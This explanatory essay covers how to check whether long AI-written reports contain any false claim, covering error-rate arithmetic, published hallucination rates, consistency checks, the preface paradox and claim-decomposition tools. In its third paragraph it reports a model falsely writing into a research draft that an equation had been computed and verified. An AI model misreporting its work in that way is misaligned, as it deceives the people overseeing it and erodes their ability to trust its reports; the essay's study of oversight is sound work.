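# How to check whether a long AI-written report contains any false claim

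## What is being asked when we ask whether a report contains any false claim?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write research reports, legal and financial analyses, code and mathematical proofs. Some of these texts contain hundreds of statements, and some proofs run to millions of steps, more than any person can check line by line. Readers still have to decide whether to rely on them. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise work they cannot fully check themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. A narrow version of this problem is determining whether a given report contains any false claim.

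A claim is a statement in a report that is true or false and that someone can judge separately from the rest, such as "The bridge opened in 1962." Headings and questions are not claims. A checker is the person or model that judges claims. Accepting a false claim is a miss, and rejecting a true one is a false alarm. A miss leaves the error in the report. A false alarm takes up the time of whoever looks into it, and people stop looking into them after enough false alarms.

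An incident in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) illustrates why overseers need an answer to this question. (A system card is the document in which an AI company describes its tests of a new model.) While working on a research draft inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified although, by OpenAI's account, it knew that this was untrue. When challenged, the model found that the script had assigned the known target value and that the integral had never produced it. A false sentence like that looks the same as an honest report of the same check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it. The question also covers false claims made without any intent to mislead, such as a wrong date copied in good faith from a bad web page.

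### Three questions that come apart

Suppose a report makes 300 claims and concludes that an old road bridge can safely carry 40-tonne lorries. One reader may want to know what share of the 300 claims is false, which is the claim-level error rate. Another may want to know whether the report contains any false claim. The share of reports that contain at least one, measured over a large number of reports, is the report-level error rate. An engineer will mostly want to know whether the conclusion is wrong and the bridge will fail.

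Suppose the report gives the wrong year for three past repaintings and is otherwise correct. It contains false claims, with a claim-level error rate of 1%, but the lorries can still cross. Now suppose its only false claim overstates the strength of the steel in the main girders. The error rate is lower, at a third of a percent, but this report is dangerous because the evidence no longer supports the conclusion that the lorries can cross.

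A conclusion can also lose its support and still be true. The bridge may hold for reasons the report never mentions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra contributed to lowering a bound on the gaps between prime numbers from 246 to 186. If a necessary step in a proof of that kind were false, the proof would not establish the bound, but 186 could still be correct. A misprinted page reference would not affect the proof.

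It is worth looking for any false claim, even if only the conclusion matters to the reader, because a reader often cannot tell in advance which claims the conclusion rests on. Finding that out can take as much expertise as checking them. An error that is harmless in the original report can also matter when someone reuses the information. For example, someone may take the repainting dates from the bridge report to estimate how fast the steel corrodes, and an error in those dates would then affect the estimate. Nearly every long text, whoever wrote it, contains some slip, so learning only that a report contains a false claim does not help anyone choose between reports. When the answer is almost certainly yes, the search is useful because it identifies the false claim, which somebody can then correct.

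### One witness against 300 checks

Proving that a report contains a false claim takes much less evidence than proving that it contains none. If a report makes 300 claims, a checker who finds a false one has a witness, which is all the proof needed, and nobody has to read the other 299. To prove that the report contains no false claim, a checker has to confirm all 300, because the last may be false even if the other 299 are true.

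Partial checking does raise the odds of a clean report, though by less than one might expect. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, and the first 150 all turn out to be true, the chance that the remaining 150 are all true as well is only 22%. The passed claims are no longer a worry, but under independence they carry no information about the rest. (How many claims a spot check needs in order to catch an error is a separate calculation.)

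One false claim is enough to show that a report contains an error, but showing that it contains none requires covering every claim, and both depend on how reliable the checker is. A claim flagged as false may be a false alarm, so somebody has to confirm it, but this is a small job because the claim has already been located and several people can examine it at leisure. A missed false claim is harder to correct because nothing marks it for re-examination, and a checker who accepts one false claim in five has not covered a report by going through it once. Covering every claim need not mean reading every claim, since a single mechanical check can sometimes verify all the steps of a proof together. A careful author can still be confident that some error remains without being able to name it, which philosophers call the preface paradox.

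### The arithmetic of 300 claims

If a report has *n* claims, each true with probability *p*, and the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another, then the probability that all of them are true is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(no false claim) = *pⁿ*

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 300, the chance that a report contains no false claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the average report contains three. With *p* = 0.999, the chance of a flawless report is about 74%. Raising it to 95% would require the author to make at most about one false claim in 5,850.

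When the claim-level error rate is small, the chance that a report contains no false claims depends almost entirely on the expected number of false claims, which is *n* times the error rate. The chance is close to *e* raised to minus that number, so it falls quickly as the report gets longer. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the 300-claim report's chance of being clean from 5% to 74%, but a 3,000-claim report with the lower error rate has only a 5% chance.

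Errors in real reports are often not independent. If someone misreads one drawing of the bridge, forty calculations based on it can be wrong. Suppose the 300 claims fall into thirty blocks of ten, and each block independently has a 1% chance of being wholly false and is otherwise wholly true. The claim-level error rate is still 1%, but the chance of a clean report is now 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If all 300 claims were either true together or false together, it would be 99%. Errors can also be spread more evenly across reports than they would be by chance. If every report contained exactly three false claims, the claim-level error rate would still be 1%, but no report would be clean.

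A claim-level error rate therefore only bounds the report-level rate. If each of a report's *n* claims has the same chance of being false, the chance that the report contains at least one false claim is between that chance and *n* times it (capped at 100%), however the errors depend on one another. For 300 claims at 0.1%, the bounds are 0.1% and 30%, and independent errors give 26%, near the upper bound. At 1%, the bounds are 1% and 100%, which are too wide to be much help. When errors cluster, more reports contain no false claims, but the others contain more of them on average. In the example with blocks of ten, a report with any false claim contains between eleven and twelve on average, against about three when errors are independent.

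### Both rates in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports rates of both kinds for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access looked for errors in each response. The first three columns of figures below show the published results for four of OpenAI's chatbot models with browsing enabled. The last column is calculated from those results, using the product formula with the average number of claims per response.

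| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model of the GPT-5 release, are nearly equal, which would be odd for responses averaging seven or eight claims if both rates counted the same errors. But the share of incorrect claims includes minor errors as well as major ones, while a response counts against the model only if it contains at least one major error. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 4.8% and the calculated 29%. Errors clustering in the same responses would also widen the gap, as would differences in response length. The published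 averages are not enough to separate the three effects.

Carried over to the bridge report, a claim-level error rate of 4.5% would mean thirteen or fourteen false claims on average and, under independence, a chance of about one in a million that there are none. That is an illustration and not a forecast, because a chat response of seven claims and a report of 300 are different kinds of work. The rate also moves a great deal with the questions and the tools. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking without web access got 40% wrong. (Where an answer consists of a single claim, the claim-level and response-level rates are the same number.)

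By December 2025, the relation between the claim-level and response-level error rates looked closer to what the arithmetic predicts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers from GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had no errors, up from 91.2% for its predecessor. It adds that claim-level error rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims. The outlet AIgazine reports that 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had a major error, which is possible only if the average response contained at least seven claims. AIgazine also gives rates of 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in OpenAI's August figures. Because the same model's results differed so much between two rounds of testing, figures from different cards are a poor basis for comparing models.

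OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one factual error of any kind, so the two measures now cover the same errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update for that model family, keeps both definitions. Instead of typical prompts, OpenAI now uses three sets on which its models are most likely to go wrong: conversations heavy in facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On all three, OpenAI found that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant. If the claim-level rate fell by that much, from 1% to 0.4%, the chance that a 300-claim report contains no errors would rise from 5% to 30%.

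A gain in the accuracy of individual claims can also disappear at the level of whole responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The 23% probably means a fall in the error rate. If so, an error rate of 1% would fall to 0.77%, and the bridge report would be about as likely to contain an error as before if it grew from 300 claims to 390.

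For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI defined only a response-level rate, again for any error and again on user-flagged conversations, and warned that the results are much higher than the true rates in ordinary use. The Next Web reported that the "hallucination rate" fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra, but didn't say which rate it meant. If 4.2% is the share of claims that are false, a 300-claim report would contain twelve or thirteen false claims. The report could contain far fewer if 4.2% is instead the share of much shorter responses that contain any error.

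All these numbers come from a checker that can miss false claims and reject true ones. In August 2025 OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grading model had extracted, and they agreed with the model on 75% of them. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to be right about errors the people had overlooked. This gives some reassurance about the grader's judgments of the claims it extracted, but doesn't show whether it missed others. False alarms distort the measured error rate more as models improve. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in five fields, including law and finance. If 1% of a report's claims are false, and the checker catches all of them but also rejects 2% of the true claims, the measured error rate is about 3%, and about two-thirds of the claims it rejects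 are true.

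## How can we know that something in a report is false without knowing what?

Even a low error rate adds up over 300 claims, so a reader can be fairly sure that a report contains an error and still have no idea where it is. What the reader believes in that case is quite definite. If the claims are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*₃₀₀, then "Some claim in this report is false" amounts to:

not *c*₁, or not *c*₂, or … or not *c*₃₀₀

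Logicians call a statement like "something in this report is false" a disjunction, which is true if at least one of its parts is true. People often know that a disjunction is true without knowing which part is true. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one guaranteed winner, for example, everybody knows that some ticket will win, but not which one.

### What the word "false" contributes

Writing out 300 denials would be tedious, and impossible for somebody who has not read the report. The words "true" and "false" make these denials unnecessary. The logician Alfred Tarski gave the example "The first sentence written by Plato is true" in *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944). Instead of saying that "Snow is white" is true, we can just say that snow is white. We can't do this with Plato's sentence, because nobody knows which sentence it was. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general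 point in *Pursuit of Truth* (1992) that the word "true" is superfluous when we have the sentence in front of us, but we need it for sentences "that are not given".

Later philosophers built a theory of truth on this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) describes. Stephen Leeds argued in 1978 that general statements about truth do the work of very long, even infinite, strings of "and" or "or". For most deflationists, this usefulness explains why we have a concept of truth at all, and they deny that truth has a deeper nature for philosophers to discover. An overseer can use the word in this way without taking a side on that. (Tarski was not a deflationist.)

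A person can therefore have evidence, and say, that a report contains a false claim even if it is in a language they cannot read or about physics they cannot follow. This general statement is interchangeable with the list of denials only if the list is complete. If the list leaves out *c*₃₀₀, and that is the only false claim in the report, the other 299 denials are all wrong even though the general statement is true.

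### Evidence from past errors

Suppose inspectors have fully checked 40 earlier bridge reports by the same AI system and found a false claim in 38 of them. Before anyone reads the forty-first, they can say there is a roughly 95% chance that it contains a false claim too. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the new report resembles the old ones. It would be weaker if the new report came from a new version of the system, covered an easier bridge or were a tenth as long.

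Some philosophers would hesitate to call this conclusion knowledge. Most people won't say they *know* their lottery ticket has lost until they hear the result, even when the odds against it are a million to one. A track record similarly makes an error very likely without anyone having seen the error itself. A 95% probability of an error may be enough for someone deciding how much to rely on a report, but it would be a poor basis for telling the author that this particular report is wrong.

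### Contradictions between claims

A contradiction gives firmer evidence. If a report dates a bridge's opening to 1962 on page 4 and to 1964 on page 31, at least one of these dates is false, unless they refer to different events, such as the start of traffic in 1962 and the official ceremony in 1964. Both dates could be false, since the bridge may have opened in 1963.

Contradictions can involve more than two claims. Suppose the report makes three claims about the bridge: it is 240 metres long, it consists of four equal spans, and each span is 65 metres long. Any two of these could be true together, but four spans of 65 metres make 260 metres, so at least one of the three is false. We don't yet know which, but we now have only three claims to check instead of 300. If a report contains five contradictions and no claim appears in more than one of them, at least five of its claims are false.

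Finding no contradictions proves much less. A report that overstates the strength of the steel and uses the wrong figure in every calculation may still be consistent. Contradictions are also easy to overlook, because 300 claims form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. A checker who compared every pair would still miss the problem with the spans.

### Consistency tests with language models

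Wikipedia is a good place to try this method, because many people write it without reading one another's articles. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that takes a single fact and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. In one case, an article dated a French nobleman's title to 1515, while a table elsewhere dated its creation 23 years earlier. The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these.

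From this sample, Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The estimate is a minimum because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. It is not an error rate, because the sampled fact may be the correct one. If the contradicting facts formed separate pairs with one false fact in each, half of them, or about 1.7% of all facts, would be false.

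The full search is still hard to automate. People labelled a set of facts by whether each contradicted something else in Wikipedia. Across pairs of one contradictory and one consistent fact, the best automatic system ranked the contradictory one as more suspect 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The "consistent" labels are provisional, because annotators read an average of 21 passages for each such fact and nobody can compare a fact with everything in Wikipedia.

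Models have an easier task when they are given all the conflicting statements. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on contradictory descriptions of where objects lay on an imaginary map. The models could either work out how two of the objects were related or point out the conflict. Over 380 such problems, GPT-4o noticed the conflict 15% of the time, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, noticed it 99% of the time.

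More recent work shows that a model may not mention a contradiction even when it is able to notice it. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six models tax cases in which the stated facts conflicted. When asked to calculate the tax, the strongest models ignored the conflict and gave the answer they would have given to the original, consistent case, but they reported the conflict when asked to verify the same facts. A model that writes a report from contradictory sources may therefore show no sign of the problem in its text. The paper's remedy is to ask the same model to check the input in a separate request, and to give no answer if it finds a conflict. This made all six models withhold answers on contradictory cases, with little loss of accuracy on consistent ones.

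When a claim contradicts a trusted record, we also know which of the two is wrong. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a model called RAD-LINTER compared items from X-ray reports with evidence from the images. It flagged 97.7% of the items that did not fit the evidence and 0.6% of those that did, and it usually identified which finding was wrong. But half of the test items were inconsistent with the evidence. If only 1% were, nearly four in ten flags would be false alarms at the same rates.

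The method also works on the checkers. If two checkers disagree about 30 claims in the bridge report, we can work out, without knowing anything about bridges, that they have made at least 30 mistakes in total, so at least one has misjudged 15 or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalises this into an alarm. The alarm uses how often the checkers agree and disagree, and goes off if no possible answer key would let every checker reach a required accuracy. It doesn't identify which checker is at fault, and it doesn't go off when all of them make the same mistake.

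Corrada-Emmanuel's worked example is mistaken. GPT-4 and a human panel each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers as "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. The paper concludes that, whatever the right answers were, the two graders could not both have been right more than half the time on each of the three kinds of case. The table below lists their grades alongside a set of right answers for which both graders were right more than half the time on each kind.

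| GPT-4's grade | Panel's grade | Number of pairs | Possible right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 A |
| A | B | 2 | 2 A |
| B | B | 10 | 10 B |
| Tie | A | 1 | 1 A |
| Tie | B | 6 | 1 A, 3 B, 2 ties |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | 3 ties |

With this answer key, GPT-4 gets 5 of the 7 A cases, 10 of the 13 B cases and all 5 ties right. The panel gets 4 of the A cases, all 13 B cases and 3 of the ties right. So the alarm should not have gone off. The idea behind it is sound, but its conclusion holds only if every possible answer key has been ruled out.

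### Failed predictions

A theory or report can also conflict with observations. Suppose five claims in the bridge report, about the steel, the girders and the supports, together imply that the deck will sink 12 millimetres under a 40-tonne lorry. Engineers park such a lorry on the bridge and measure 19 millimetres. At least one of the five claims is false, but the measurement does not show which.

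The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need many others to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong, but not which. For example, astronomers found Neptune after Uranus strayed from its predicted path, which had been calculated from an incomplete list of planets. Some of them looked for another planet when Mercury also strayed, but this time the mistake was in Newton's theory of gravity.

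A prediction also relies on assumptions from outside the report, and these may be wrong. For example, the lorry may weigh 60 tonnes, or the gauge may be faulty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that at least one of the five claims is false and, independently, a 2% chance of a measurement mistake, and that either kind of error would make the prediction fail. After the failed test, the probability that the report contains a false claim is about 72%. If the engineers had measured carefully enough to cut the 2% to 0.1%, the probability would be 98%. A failed prediction is strong evidence against a report only when the outside assumptions are much less likely to be false than the claims being tested.

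Similarly, in mathematics, a counterexample to a claimed theorem shows that its proof contains a mistake, even if the proof is an obfuscated argument, meaning one whose flaw nobody can feasibly locate.

### The preface paradox

It may seem odd for an author to stand by every claim in a report and also to believe that one of them is false. The logician David Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, argued that careful authors do exactly this. Makinson's example was a textbook on the foundations of mathematics by Raymond Wilder, whose preface of 1952 acknowledged "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". The argument goes like this:

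1. An author makes a large number of statements in a book and, with good reason, believes each of them.
2. Readers have found errors in the author's earlier books, in statements that the author had also believed. The author therefore has good reason to believe that the new book contains an error.
3. To believe this is to believe that the statements in the book are not all true.
4. The statements in the book cannot all be true together with the statement that they are not all true.
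5. So the author has good reason for each of a set of beliefs, and knows that they cannot all be true.

Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set as a whole is not, and that the paradox arises from confusing the rationality of each belief with the rationality of the set. Makinson admitted the perhaps unwelcome implication that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs will have to change some of them, although nothing is wrong with any of them individually. Wilder's modesty was justified, since the 1982 reprint has three pages of errata, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

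### Degrees of belief

One reply treats belief as a matter of degree, so that believing something outright means giving it a probability above some threshold, say 90%. An author who gives each of 300 independent claims a probability of 99% believes all of them. The author also believes that at least one is false, because the probability of that is 95%. These probabilities are consistent, and the conflict appears only when the author converts them to outright beliefs.

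The reply also explains why length matters. If each claim is 99% likely to be true, the author would believe that the whole report is true when it makes up to 10 claims, and that it contains an error when it makes 230 or more. In between, the author would believe neither.

It works less well for mathematics, which was Wilder's subject. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 100%, so it cannot describe someone who is 99% sure of one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on epistemic paradoxes, a student must pick 100 logical truths from a list that also contains contradictions. The student believes each answer but also believes that at least one is wrong. If all the answers are right, that second belief is itself a contradiction.

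### Giving up the conjunction rule

A threshold for belief conflicts with the conjunction rule, which many people take for granted. Under this rule, if you rationally believe each of two claims, you may believe both together. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed the conflict in 1961 with a lottery that has 100 tickets and one winner. If 99% probability is enough for belief, you may believe of each ticket that it will lose. By the conjunction rule, you may also believe that all of them will lose, although you know that one will win. Kyburg called insistence on the rule "conjunctivitis" and gave the rule up.

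*Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) gives a good answer to the objection that people cannot reason without combining their beliefs. An engineer who calculates a safe load, for example, has to rely on the strength of the steel and the depth of the girders at the same time. Combining beliefs loses some certainty, but the chance that a combined statement is false is never more than the sum of the chances that its parts are false. Five claims at 99% each are together at least 95% likely to be true, whether or not they are independent. With 100 such claims, the guaranteed minimum is zero. So the engineer can safely combine the few claims in one calculation, even though a report's author cannot safely combine all the claims in the report. *Reasoning without the conjunction closure* develops a similar approach with several levels of confidence.

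Another objection is that if inconsistent beliefs can be rational, a contradiction no longer seems to be a reason to change one's mind. Makinson suggests tolerating an inconsistency when it takes many beliefs to produce it and removing it would be difficult. The bridge's two opening dates don't meet these conditions, because only two claims conflict and an afternoon in an archive might settle the matter. The inconsistency in the preface meets both. If any one of the 300 claims is removed, the rest are consistent with the admission of error, so the inconsistency doesn't show which claims to check. The author could drop the admission, which would ignore experience, or cut claims until the report was very thin. Makinson recommends checking the claims repeatedly for as long as the effort is bearable.

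### Keeping the conjunction rule

Other philosophers defend the rule. Hannes Leitgeb's argument, called the review paradox, considers what happens over time to people who give it up. Suppose the threshold for belief is 90% and an engineer gives each of two independent claims a probability of 92%. The engineer believes each claim but not the two together, since their joint probability is about 85%. A reviewer then confirms the first claim beyond doubt, which raises the joint probability to 92%, so the engineer now believes both together. Yet the engineer has only learned something they already believed, and it seems this should not change anyone's beliefs.

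Anyone who treats belief as a matter of degree can accept this result. Moving from 92% confidence in a claim to certainty means learning something, even if one already believed the claim. If confirming a claim that everyone already accepted could not raise confidence in the whole report, checking the report would be pointless.

Another way to keep the rule is to deny that authors hold inconsistent beliefs. Clarke's *Preface Writers Are Consistent* defends this view with sensitivism, the theory that what a person believes can vary with the context. An author might also believe only that errors are *likely*, which is compatible with believing every claim in the book. This is plausible when the only evidence of errors is the book's length, since a reviewer could hardly declare on that basis alone that it contains errors. It is less convincing for an author whose last ten books all needed corrections.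 None of these replies gives the author a reason to think the book is free of errors. They differ on what the author may believe outright, and an overseer who works with probabilities does not have to settle that.

### When the report itself contains the admission

Makinson's author admits to errors in the body of the book. Suppose instead that the bridge report ends with claim 301: "This report contains at least one false claim." If any of the first 300 claims is false, claim 301 is true. But suppose all 300 are true. If claim 301 is also true, the report contains no false claim, so claim 301 is false. If claim 301 is false, the report contains a false claim, namely claim 301 itself, so claim 301 is true. This is the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"), except that whether it arises here depends on facts about the bridge.

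An author can't prove that the rest of a report contains an error just by adding a sentence at the end. But assuming that every claim is either true or false seems to allow such a proof. Claim 301 leads to a contradiction whenever the other 300 claims are all true, so they cannot all be true. Since that result is absurd, the argument must go wrong somewhere.

Quine's *Pursuit of Truth* describes a standard remedy, which is to divide the word "true" into levels. At the lowest level, "true" and "false" apply only to sentences that do not use these words. At the next level, they also apply to sentences that use the lowest-level words, and so on. This removes the paradox because claim 301 then means that at least one of the first 300 claims is false, and whether that is true depends only on those 300 claims.

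If a report makes 300 claims and then adds, as claim 301, that at least one of them is false, the report must contain a false claim. Either at least one of the first 300 is false, or they are all true and claim 301 is false. A reader can know this before checking anything, but it gives no information about the bridge, so a checker should leave claim 301 out of the error count.

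## How is a long report divided into claims that can be checked?

A report's paragraphs mix facts, opinions and advice, so someone has to list the claims before they can be checked one by one. Researchers call this step decomposition, and most automatic fact-checkers for long texts begin with it. If a false claim is left off the list, even a good checker will miss it.

### One paragraph, from prose to verdicts

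Suppose the bridge report contains this paragraph:

> The bridge is among the most handsome in the county. It opened in 1962, and the council has repainted it three times, most recently in 2010, which slowed the corrosion of the main girders. In 2019 inspectors found that they had lost less than 4% of their thickness. The council should inspect them again within five years.

The checker starts by selecting the parts that evidence could confirm or refute. The opening sentence is an opinion and the last one is advice, so the checker drops both. An opinion can stay if the text attributes it to somebody. "Critics admire the bridge" would count as a claim about the critics under the instructions in *TriQua* (2026), a recent method of this kind.

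Splitting the remaining two sentences gives five claims:

1. It opened in 1962.
2. The council has repainted it three times.
3. The council last repainted it in 2010.
4. The repainting slowed the corrosion of the main girders.
5. In 2019 inspectors found that they had lost less than 4% of their thickness.

These claims can't yet be checked on their own. "They" in claim 5 has to become "the main girders", and every claim needs the name of the bridge, because a search for a bridge that opened in 1962 would return hundreds. The checker then looks for evidence on each claim, perhaps in old newspapers for the opening date and in the inspectors' report for the girders.

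Finally, the checker judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Only a contradicted claim can show that the report contains a false claim. If a search turns up nothing about the 2010 repainting, the council may still have done it.

### From FActScore to FaStfact

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to short biographies written by chatbots. It split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and compared these with Wikipedia. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, because a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. On average, Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts in a ChatGPT biography.

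Paying people to check one biography cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. At its best, it gave overall scores within two percentage points of the human ones, but it was less reliable on individual facts. A checker that wrongly passes ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others still gets the overall percentage exactly right. The automatic version is therefore good enough for ranking chatbots, but not for finding a particular false claim.

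FActScore suits biographies because their facts are rarely debatable and Wikipedia seldom contradicts itself about them. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, was meant for a wider range of subjects. *HalluLens* (2025) describes how SAFE replaced Wikipedia with a search engine and added two steps, one that rewrites vague references such as "he" and one that discards claims irrelevant to the user's question.

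*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE turned almost everything into a claim, including "3.2 is a number". SAFE split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." The paper's own tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a specific event or state, and keeps details such as time and place. For each sentence, it also reads up to three sentences before and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. Three people compared lists of claims from the two tools and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

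Even well-formed claims can be hard to settle. When annotators checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against Google results, the results supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3%, and left the other 42% unresolved. A lack of evidence may be one reason. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaStfact* that most of these tools read only the snippet under each search result, a few dozen words at most. Their own tool collects the text of the whole page. To save money, it also lets a model judge a claim from memory when the model is confident enough. This is risky when looking for a single false claim, because the tool never searches for evidence on the claims that the model confidently misjudges.

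### Testing the list itself

A list of claims can be tested before anyone checks whether the claims are true. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) test whether each claim follows from the text, meaning that it must be true if the text is, and whether the list covers every checkable detail. The sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two such details, the number of stars and the number of stripes. A list whose only claim is that the flag has numerous stars and stripes misses both.

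Metropolitansky and Larson also built an extraction tool, Claimify, which checks a sentence for ambiguity before splitting it. For example, "The council repaired the girders and the deck in 2005 and 2010" may mean that the council repaired both in both years, or the girders in 2005 and the deck in 2010. If the surrounding text doesn't show which meaning is intended, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. This happened with 3.2% of sentences when Claimify used OpenAI's GPT-4o. An overseer should pass these sentences to a person, since otherwise nobody will check them.

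The table below compares four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. DnD, an earlier method, splits sentences and restores context in a single request to a model.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
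| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

Claimify has the best overall balance, but DnD has the best coverage of checkable details. Coverage matters most to someone looking for any false claim, because a false claim that is left out will be missed, while including an opinion only wastes some time. However, about one in nine of DnD's claims does not follow from the text.

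Claimify leaves out 12.4% of checkable details. At that rate, 37 of the bridge report's 300 claims would never reach a checker. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, there is a 31% chance that at least one of those 37 is false. GPT-4o both produced and graded Claimify's lists of claims, but human annotators found a similar share missing in a test of another tool, FaStfact. They added about 2.2 missing claims per answer, or 12% of the claims on the corrected lists.

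Another test measures whether a claim has kept enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson had a model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible, then checked both versions against Google results. For 6.5% of Claimify's claims, the results supported only the original version, so checking that version could miss an error. For another 5.0%, the results supported only the fuller version, so checking the original could raise a false alarm.

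### The best size for a claim

Splitting a report into claims has no natural end point. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains a claim about each state, but it could be split further to include "California exists."

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that the best size for a claim depends on the checker. In one example, a passage describes a surfer, Owen, who suffered a head injury in 2015 and returned to competition in 2017. FActScore's instructions divide it into at least seven claims, such as "Owen made a comeback in 2017". But a checker based on a small Llama model was most confident when each claim contained about two facts. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a program to decide whether to split each claim further, and rewarded it when the checker became more confident. On average, this raised accuracy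 by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rewarding confidence turned out to be risky. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tried the method on long Copilot answers. The method produced fewer than two claims per answer. It accepted 94% of the answers that the evidence supported, but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search for a large claim is less likely to find evidence against the one part that is false.

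Their own method made about 31 claims per answer and caught 50% of the unsupported answers, but also rejected 39% of the supported ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the two methods used different models as checkers. Splitting as finely as possible did not work best either. Across six tests, FActScore's instructions produced an average of 23 claims per text and scored 66 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. The new method produced an average of 8 claims and scored 72.

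### Errors that get lost in the splitting

Ideally, a text would be true exactly when all the claims on its list are true. This works for statements joined by "and", but not for "Either the new paint or the drier weather slowed the corrosion", which can be true even if one half is false. *TRUST Agents* (2026) therefore has a model write a logical formula for how the claims fit together and list any causal links between them. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

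A tool can't catch an error in a claim it never extracts. Suppose a report says "The old bridge could carry 20 tonnes" and "Its replacement can carry twice as much." Together these sentences claim that the new bridge can carry 40 tonnes, but a tool that works sentence by sentence can miss that claim. Wan and colleagues also found that SAFE's relevance step sometimes discards valid claims.

Dropping a qualifier can also remove an error from the list of claims. Suppose a report says that inspectors found no cracks in any of the eight girders, but they examined only two. If the list says only "Inspectors found no cracks," it no longer contains the error. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies." If the list includes only "Miller has been described as an architect," a checker may confirm it with a page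 about another Miller, who designs buildings.

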